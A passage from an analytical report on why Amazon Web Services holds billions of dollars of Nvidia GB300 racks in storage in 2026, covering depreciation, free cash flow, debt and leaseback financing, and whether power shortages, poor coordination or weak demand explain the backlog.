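Even a large number of idle racks would cost little relative to the company's size. Racks worth $3 billion would cost about $60 million a quarter to finance at 8% a year. The company would also lose at most about $770 million a quarter in rent, less than 2% of AWS's $46.0 billion in sales for the third quarter of 2026.

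### Why a stored rack reduces cash before profit

When AWS pays for a rack, Amazon's cash falls by the full price at once. Amazon records the rack as an asset and deducts its cost from profit gradually, through depreciation. In its annual report for 2025, Amazon (2026) gives servers and networking equipment a useful life of five to six years and deducts the same amount each year.

Amazon is more likely to depreciate a GB300 rack over five years than six. Its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* say that at the start of 2025 the company cut the estimated useful life of some servers and networking equipment from six years to five, because technology was developing faster, particularly in AI. The change added $1.4 billion to depreciation that year.

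Amazon's policy on property and equipment gives the depreciation method and useful lives but doesn't specify when depreciation starts. Under US accounting rules, companies generally begin to depreciate equipment when it is ready for its intended use. A rack that still needs power, coolant and testing isn't ready, so its cost normally stays in an account called construction in progress until it is. Long Yue reports that companies record most of their stored racks in that account, but doesn't cite an Amazon document.

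Suppose AWS pays for a rack in August 2026 and puts it into service at the start of December, with a useful life of five years.

| Period | Cash paid for the rack | Depreciation charged against profit |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2026 | $3.7 million | None |
| October to December 2026 | None | $62,000 |
| 2027 | None | $740,000 |

Accounting rules let a company add some interest to the cost of an asset while preparing the asset for use, and Amazon does this with part of its interest. If Amazon did so for stored racks, that interest too would reduce profit only later, through depreciation.

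A fall in the rack's market value wouldn't necessarily reduce profit either. Amazon writes down equipment only if it doesn't expect the equipment's future cash flows, before discounting, to cover its recorded cost. If a rack cost $3.7 million and would now sell for $3 million, but Amazon expected it to bring in $6 million after operating costs, Amazon wouldn't write it down. A long delay could still prompt a review, since Amazon's policy requires one after a significant change in how it uses an asset.

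The cost of racks held in construction in progress is included in that account's total, but outsiders can't separate it from the cost of unfinished buildings. Long Yue's claim that such racks leave no trace in a company's accounts is therefore a little too strong. Amazon's construction in progress was $71.7 billion at the end of 2025, up from $46.6 billion a year earlier, according to the property table in the same annual report (Amazon, 2026). Racks worth $6 billion would be about 8% of the 2025 total.

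AWS doesn't always pay for equipment on the day it takes ownership. The value of property and equipment that Amazon had acquired but not yet paid for rose by $10.2 billion during 2025. AWS may therefore not have paid for some of the racks it received in September 2026 until the next quarter.

### How much of Amazon's cash outflow the racks explain

Amazon plans to spend $220 billion on capital expenditure (long-lived assets such as buildings and servers) in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025. Most of the 2026 spending is for AI, but it also covers robots and satellites, according to ABC News' *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates* (2026).

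Free cash flow is Amazon's operating cash flow minus its purchases of property and equipment, net of proceeds from sales and incentives. It turned negative in the 12 months to June 2026, according to Amazon's second-quarter results (Amazon, 2026), and fell much further in the third-quarter results. The table's purchase figures for the two 2026 periods are operating cash flow minus free cash flow.

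| 12 months to | Cash from operations | Net purchases of property and equipment | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $139.5 billion | $128.3 billion | $11.2 billion |
| June 2026 | $161.4 billion | $169.0 billion | −$7.6 billion |
| September 2026 | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | −$42.4 billion |

Amazon's operations brought in more cash in each period, but its purchases grew faster. Free cash flow was already negative in June, so the racks described in the August emails can't have turned it negative.

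That was the background when Felton, AWS's finance chief, joked that Kalyanaraman had turned free cash flow negative. Kalyanaraman didn't dispute it, according to Long Yue. Sunil, citing Benzinga, reports that Kalyanaraman called the AI business "hugely free cash flow negative" and expected the company's free cash flow to stay negative for another couple of years. Kalyanaraman runs infrastructure for all of AWS, so the joke applies to far more than the racks in storage.

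The early deliveries could account for part of the later fall in free cash flow. Purchases over the 12 months to September were $41.7 billion higher than over the 12 months to June. AWS expected $8 billion of GB300 racks to arrive early, in August and September, which is less than a fifth of that increase. Even if AWS had paid for all of them by the end of September, free cash flow without them would still have been about −$34 billion. Their effect was probably smaller than $8 billion, because AWS would have installed and paid for some of the racks that quarter under the old terms.

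Paying earlier also affects cash flow only once. If AWS starts paying two months earlier for $3 billion of racks a month, it brings $6 billion of payments forward into the first year. After that it pays $3 billion a month, as it would have anyway. Two more years of negative free cash flow would therefore have to come from growth in Amazon's spending, and installing the stored racks faster wouldn't prevent it.

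Amazon's operating margin in the third quarter was 13.9%, the highest in its history, but much of the equipment it bought in 2026 has barely begun to depreciate. If half of the $220 billion went on servers with a five-year life, those servers would eventually add $22 billion a year to Amazon's expenses, compared with operating income of $80 billion in 2025.

In a letter to shareholders, Jassy recalls that AWS's early growth also pushed up Amazon's capital expenditure and held down its free cash flow. At a planning review in 2014, a senior leader asked, "Tell me again why we're doing this business?" AWS went on to become Amazon's most profitable division. The precedent is encouraging, but the sums are now far larger, and GPUs may become obsolete faster than the general-purpose servers AWS was buying in 2014.

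Amazon has borrowed heavily to cover the gap. A $25 billion bond sale in July 2026 brought the debt it had issued that year to $92 billion, more than Alphabet, Meta or Oracle had issued, according to Fortune (2026). Investors ordered 2.5 times the bonds on offer, down from 3.2 times in March, and Amazon had to pay extra interest on its longest-term bonds. The weaker demand gave Amazon a reason to look for other sources of money.

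### The plan to sell chips and lease them back

The *Financial Times* first reported Amazon's proposed $8 billion sale and leaseback of Nvidia chips on 2 October 2026, citing people familiar with the matter. Amazon wanted to strengthen its balance sheet, according to KSL's *Amazon seeks to offload $8 billion of Nvidia chips to investors*.

A special purpose vehicle, a separate company set up for the deal, would buy the chips from Amazon and rent them back to it. The vehicle would borrow most of the money and sell a stake of up to 10% to outside investors. Amazon would own no part of the vehicle.

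If the vehicle's backers wanted a return of 8% a year and expected the chips to be worthless after five years, Amazon would receive $8 billion at the start and pay about $162 million a month, for a total of about $9.7 billion.

The investors' stake would give lenders little protection if the chips lost value. If that value fell evenly to zero over five years, the chips would lose $1.6 billion in the first year, twice the investors' 10% stake of $800 million. The lenders would therefore depend mainly on Amazon's rent, which Amazon would presumably have to pay even if it had no use for the chips.

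Deutscher writes that the sale would take the chips and the vehicle's debt off Amazon's balance sheet, which could help its credit rating. The relief would be partial, because Amazon's accounting policy requires it to record the fixed payments on a long lease as a liability. Under US rules, a leaseback that covers nearly all of an asset's useful life doesn't count as a sale, and the seller has to treat the money as a loan. To avoid that, Amazon would need a shorter lease, which would leave investors with chips to sell or rent out when it ends.

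A true sale would raise free cash flow by about $8 billion in the year it closed, because Amazon's measure includes the proceeds from selling equipment. The rent would reduce free cash flow in later years. Even with the sale, free cash flow for the year to September would have been about −$34 billion.

The reports disagree about whether the chips are already running. Deutscher says they are in five Amazon data centers, while Long Yue says they are in more than ten across five states, so one of them may have confused the number of states with the number of buildings. The News International's *Amazon seeks to offload billions of Nvidia chips to investors* (2026) says Amazon "is installing" the chips, so some may not have been in service yet. They also may not be GB300s, because Deutscher calls them Grace Blackwell chips, a name that also covers the older GB200. None of this supports the idea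 that Amazon was selling chips it had in storage.

By early December 2026 there was no news report that the sale had closed, and none that Amazon had dropped it.

Amazon did complete a different kind of leaseback agreement. In November, a Blackstone property trust agreed to buy 75% of two joint ventures that own 13 new AWS data center buildings, in a deal worth about $5 billion (Rojas, 2026, *AWS sells majority stake in data centers to Blackstone for $5 billion*). AWS will lease the space back for up to 32 years. The capitalization rate (yearly net rent divided by price) is 7.0%. Buildings are easier to finance this way than chips because they can keep earning rent for decades.

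Amazon had reportedly told banks in July that it would sell no more debt in 2026, but on 4 December it also raised $13 billion from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for the value of Amazon shares. The notes pay only 0.75% a year, according to *Amazon closes a $13 billion convertible, due 2030* (Second Order by TKN, 2026). Investors accept the low rate because they can profit from the exchange if Amazon's shares rise more than 30% above their price when the terms were set. Amazon may spend the money on data centers or chips, but its filing doesn't commit it to either.

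## How to judge whether the chips are idle, and why

AWS could be holding racks in warehouses for four reasons. The racks might be an ordinary short buffer between the factory and the data hall. Some sites might lack power. AWS teams might be matching racks to halls poorly. Or AWS might have bought more GPUs than its customers want, a doubt that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, has raised. Several of these could be true at once.

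### How the wait determines the stock

The length of the wait would be the best evidence of whether AWS has a routine buffer or a serious backlog, but AWS hasn't published it. The wait also determines how many chips accumulate, because in a steady state that number equals the delivery rate multiplied by the average wait (Little's law).

At $3 billion of racks a month, a six-week wait leaves about $4.5 billion of racks in storage, or about 1,200 racks at $3.7 million each. A three-month wait leaves $9 billion, or about 2,400 racks. A company that fills dozens of halls a month could justify six weeks as a buffer against halls being finished late. Three months is harder to justify because Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every year.

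The rule assumes a steady flow. AWS probably didn't have one in the autumn of 2026, because staff expected an unusually large delivery in August. If the forecasts were right and every rack waited exactly three months, none of the August racks would have left storage before November. AWS would have had $11 billion of racks in storage at the end of October and $9 billion at the end of November.

An average wait can also hide a few racks that are stuck for much longer. Suppose 90% of the racks leave after a week and the other 10% wait a year. The average wait is then about six weeks, and the stock is about $4.2 billion, of which $3.6 billion is racks that wait a year. If every rack waited six weeks instead, the stock would be nearly the same size.

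### An ordinary buffer

If the racks are a normal buffer, most should leave within a few weeks for a data hall that AWS chose before they arrived. The number of racks waiting should also stay about the same from month to month.

Amazon's account of staging fits this picture, but the company hasn't published waiting times to support it. The August email about a team with no installation forecast doesn't fit, at least for the racks that team was handling.

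However, the emails don't show that the backlog of racks is new. Suppliers used to bear the cost of such waits, so AWS could have come to own billions of dollars' worth of waiting racks without any of them waiting longer than before.

For the pile to stay stable, AWS must also install racks as fast as they arrive. Jassy said in October that AWS was installing one AI chip about every 14 seconds, which is about 185,000 in a 30-day month. At $3.7 million per rack, $3 billion of racks contain roughly 58,000 GPUs, so AWS seems to install three times as many chips as it receives early.

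But the 185,000 includes Amazon's own Trainium chips, while the 58,000 counts only GPUs. In its first-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported that it had landed more than 2.1 million AI chips in 12 months and that more than half were Trainium. If Trainium still made up more than half in October, fewer than 93,000 of the chips that AWS installed each month came from Nvidia or other suppliers. The 58,000 GPUs in the early racks equal more than 60% of that number.

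The installation rate also appears to cover AWS sites worldwide and to include Nvidia GPUs in ordinary servers, while the emails are about GB300 racks at US facilities. The $3 billion covers only the racks that AWS receives early, and AWS may be getting others on the old terms.

To tell whether the number of racks in storage is growing, outsiders would need arrival and installation figures for the same group of racks. If AWS received 58,000 GB300 GPUs in a month and installed 50,000, it would add about 110 racks, worth about $410 million, to storage.

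The first-quarter figure is a weak hint that the stock of idle chips is growing. Amazon landed 2.1 million chips in a year, or one every 15 seconds, and the pace in October was hardly faster. Yet its net purchases of property and equipment were almost two-thirds higher in the year to September 2026 than in calendar 2025. Racks in warehouses could account for part of that difference, but so could more expensive memory, more powerful chips and spending on halls that haven't opened. Amazon may also use "landed" to mean delivered, in which case the two rates measure different stages.

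### A power shortage at some sites

If the cause is a lack of power, racks should be waiting in storage near halls that are otherwise ready, and should leave in batches when those halls get power. Sites with spare power should have no such backlog. AWS should also be pressing its utilities and looking for temporary power.

Some of this is now public. Business Insider's sources described sites with space but too little available power, AWS tracks threats to its secured power on a dashboard, and Amazon complained to the Oregon regulator about PacifiCorp's late connections. But no outlet has linked specific stored racks to a specific hall without power.

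Amazon had also acknowledged a power problem well before the emails. On its October 2025 earnings call, Jassy said that power was the current bottleneck and that chips might be later, according to an automated summary by the AI software company VectorShift. By August 2026, AWS seems to have been short of both, since it was paying early to secure racks that some of its sites couldn't run.

A few late sites could leave thousands of racks in storage even while AWS as a whole kept growing quickly. In its shareholder letter for 2025, Amazon says AWS added 3.9 GW of power capacity that year, or about 325 MW a month, and expects to double its total capacity by the end of 2027. Racks worth $9 billion would need about 375 MW of site power. AWS added that much about every five weeks in 2025, though much of the new capacity goes to Trainium and ordinary servers.

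AWS could get some power sooner by paying more to use the data centers of neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs and already have sites running. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Jassy told investors that relying on neoclouds makes a cloud provider's operating margin about 35 percentage points worse than leasing data centers for the long term. Jassy said AWS owns most of its capacity or leases it for long periods. AWS may therefore prefer to keep some racks in storage for a few weeks until its own halls are ready.

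#### Microsoft's unplugged chips

In November 2025, Nadella said that Microsoft might have chips it could not plug in, and that this was already his problem. He said he lacked "warm shells", meaning buildings with power and cooling ready for servers.

Nadella's account is good evidence that a large cloud company can have strong demand and idle chips at the same time. It is weaker evidence of a grid shortage, because a building can lack power and cooling when the utility's work is finished but the building's own electrical work isn't. Nadella was also answering worries about a surplus of computing, so he had a reason to emphasise a problem that implied strong demand. He didn't say how many chips were idle or how long they had waited.

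The wider shortage continued into late 2026. In November, InfoQ relayed practitioners' reports of similar constraints at providers other than AWS. Those reports don't show whether Microsoft still had chips it couldn't plug in, because a customer who can't get a machine can't tell whether the provider is short of chips, power or finished buildings.

### Poor coordination inside AWS

If poor coordination rather than a power shortage were delaying the chips, AWS would have empty positions with power and liquid cooling at some sites while suitable racks waited near others. Its teams would also be working from different dates, and AWS could shorten the wait with a shared schedule, without more power.

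The emails and the staff meeting offer some support for this. At least one team had no "clear forecasted path" for its racks, and Kalyanaraman said forecasts changed almost daily. But nobody has reported empty positions that those racks could have filled, so the team may have lacked a forecast only because no one could tell when the halls would have power.

According to Millward, Jassy said Amazon has planned its capital expenditure for the next eight to ten quarters and can see very large capacity deals as far ahead as 2029. This supports the spokesperson's claim that Amazon has an overall plan. However, a supply-chain team can't use a 2028 budget to work out which hall in Virginia will have power next month.

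Another sign of planning trouble is Kalyanaraman's 2023 promise to Jassy that the shortage would end before 2027, which Long Yue cites from Business Insider. But in July 2026, Millward reported that Jassy was telling investors AWS would fall short of demand in 2027 too, and had called the demand for 2028 "striking".

The promise was about the balance between customers' demand and AWS's capacity, so it doesn't show that AWS sends racks to the wrong places. But it could help explain why there are too few halls. If AWS underestimated demand in 2023 and 2024, it would have started too few of the halls due to open in 2026, and racks it ordered later could arrive before it had anywhere to put them. Today's teams couldn't correct that earlier planning mistake by sharing better schedules.

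Microsoft misjudged demand too. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told investors in October 2025 that she had thought the company would catch up with demand, but it had not. She expected the shortage to last at least until June 2026. Since two of the largest cloud companies made the same error, unexpectedly fast growth in AI probably explains it better than anything specific to AWS.

### Weak demand

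If AWS had bought more GPUs than customers wanted, the surplus should appear first in data halls that already have power. Installed GPUs would sit unused, AWS would cut prices to rent them out, and customers could get machines whenever they liked. Sales growth would slow. AWS would also be trying to postpone deliveries, but under Early Rack Receipt it is taking ownership of GPUs sooner.

Most of the available evidence suggests the opposite. Jassy said on a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that AWS's capacity was sold out for 2026 and "largely sold out" for 2027, and that "a good chunk" of 2028 was sold too, according to The Information's *AWS Largely Sold Out Of Capacity Into 2028, Jassy Says*.

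AWS can run out of computing capacity to sell partly because some of its racks are still in warehouses rather than installed, powered and tested. Being sold out therefore doesn't prove that customers would also take the stored racks.

Customers would probably use the stored racks if AWS could power them, because the racks are few compared with what AWS is already installing. Even $9 billion of racks would contain only about 175,000 GPUs, slightly fewer than the number of AI chips AWS installs in a month. A GB300 GPU does more work than a typical Trainium chip, so this comparison understates what the racks could do. Still, one or two extra months' worth of installations couldn't create a surplus when Amazon expects the shortage to last through 2027.

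Amazon's financial results are better evidence than remarks on a podcast, because the company can face lawsuits and regulators if it misstates them. AWS's sales grew 39.3% in the third quarter, up from 37% in the second, and growth has accelerated for six quarters in a row, according to Wallstreetcn's translation of the earnings call. Amazon projects growth of more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, but those are forecasts, and Amazon wants investors to accept its spending.

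AWS's profits don't suggest a surplus either. Its operating income was $17.8 billion on sales of $46.0 billion, a margin of 38.7%, up from about 34.5% a year earlier. If AWS had many idle GPUs in working halls, it would be charging their depreciation against profit while earning nothing from them, so the margin would probably fall. It did slip from the 39.4% that Fortune (2026) reported for the second quarter, but Jassy said AWS was absorbing heavy depreciation and higher memory costs. Racks in storage hardly affect the margin, since AWS normally wouldn't have started to depreciate them.

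Prices for older chips also suggest a shortage. Jassy told investors that short-term capacity on the previous generation of Trainium was selling above its price in the first half of the year, according to Wallstreetcn. Customers normally want a discount on older chips. High rents for Nvidia GPUs at other cloud companies are also consistent with a shortage.

#### The $578 billion backlog

AWS's backlog, the value of future business that customers have already signed for, reached $578 billion at the end of September, up from $496 billion three months earlier. It grew about 17% that quarter, while AWS's sales grew about 9%. At the current rate of sales, AWS would need a little over three years to fulfill it.

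Customers are thus committing to new services faster than AWS is delivering them. The backlog could be growing because AWS can't open data halls quickly enough, or because customers have begun to sign longer contracts. It also includes every kind of AWS service, so it doesn't show how much demand for GB300 racks is unmet.

Some of the largest commitments don't involve Nvidia chips. In its first-quarter results, Amazon said OpenAI had committed to use about 2 GW of Trainium capacity, ramping up from 2027, and Anthropic would secure up to 5 GW. In theory, customers could be short of Trainium while AWS had too many Nvidia racks, but that seems unlikely because AWS announced plans for 2 million more Nvidia GPUs in August 2026, the month of the emails.

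Marcus's doubt is more persuasive for later years. The backlog's value depends on whether customers can pay, and AI companies need to keep raising money or increasing their sales to meet commitments of this size. Amazon has also helped finance Anthropic, one of AWS's largest customers, and owns a stake in it. Amazon lists Nvidia, its main outside supplier of AI chips, among the customers with new AWS agreements. Deals like these can make demand look more independent than it is.

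Jassy describes the backlog as diversified, and the same list includes Salesforce, Verizon and NATO, which don't depend on investors' enthusiasm for AI. Amazon doesn't disclose each customer's share of the $578 billion. If a few AI companies account for most of it, AWS could have too many GPUs in 2028, even though it had too few running in August 2026.

Amazon's reports of unmet demand make it less likely that AWS is storing racks because demand is weak. If AWS were installing them slowly to save electricity and labour, it would have little reason to turn customers away. In the shareholder letter, Amazon says that capacity constraints left some demand unserved and that two large customers had asked to buy all of AWS's 2026 capacity on Graviton, its general-purpose processor. Graviton doesn't compete directly with Nvidia's GPUs, but it needs space and power in the same data centers.

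### Disclosures that would settle the matter

Amazon could resolve most of these questions with a few figures from its own records.

| Disclosure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Number of racks in storage, grouped by how long they have waited | Whether the pile is a routine buffer or a backlog, and how many racks are stuck |
| GB300 racks received and installed each month in the US | Whether the pile is growing |
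| The reason each group of racks is waiting | How much of the delay comes from the grid, construction, cooling or a missing assignment |
| Powered positions that could take a GB300 rack but are empty | Whether better coordination would help |
| Share of installed GPUs that customers are using | Whether demand is weak |
| Share of the backlog owed by the largest customers | How much future demand depends on a few AI companies |

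To be useful, the reasons would have to be more specific than "waiting for power". Utilisation would also need a clear definition, because a customer can pay for a reserved GPU and leave it idle. AWS would count that GPU as sold, while Marcus could fairly see it as a sign of weak demand.

The figures Amazon gave with its third-quarter results aren't enough to answer any of these questions. Its accounts also combine the cost of racks with other costs, so a rise in the value of equipment that Amazon has acquired but not yet paid for could come from racks, buildings or robots. Early Rack Receipt might reduce that value if AWS now pays suppliers as soon as it takes ownership.

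Amazon also didn't disclose how many racks were in storage or how long they waited there in its November and early December 2026 announcements about faster construction, the Blackstone deal and the convertible notes.

Amazon's annual report for 2026, due in early 2027, should give a new total for construction in progress, but that total is unlikely to separate stored racks from unfinished buildings.

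AWS has commercial reasons to keep the details private. A list of late sites would help its competitors, and Nvidia reportedly considers whether a customer's data centers are ready when it allocates chips. Publishing the average wait across all US sites would reveal much less, but combined with the monthly value of deliveries, it would give a reasonable estimate of how much equipment is in storage.
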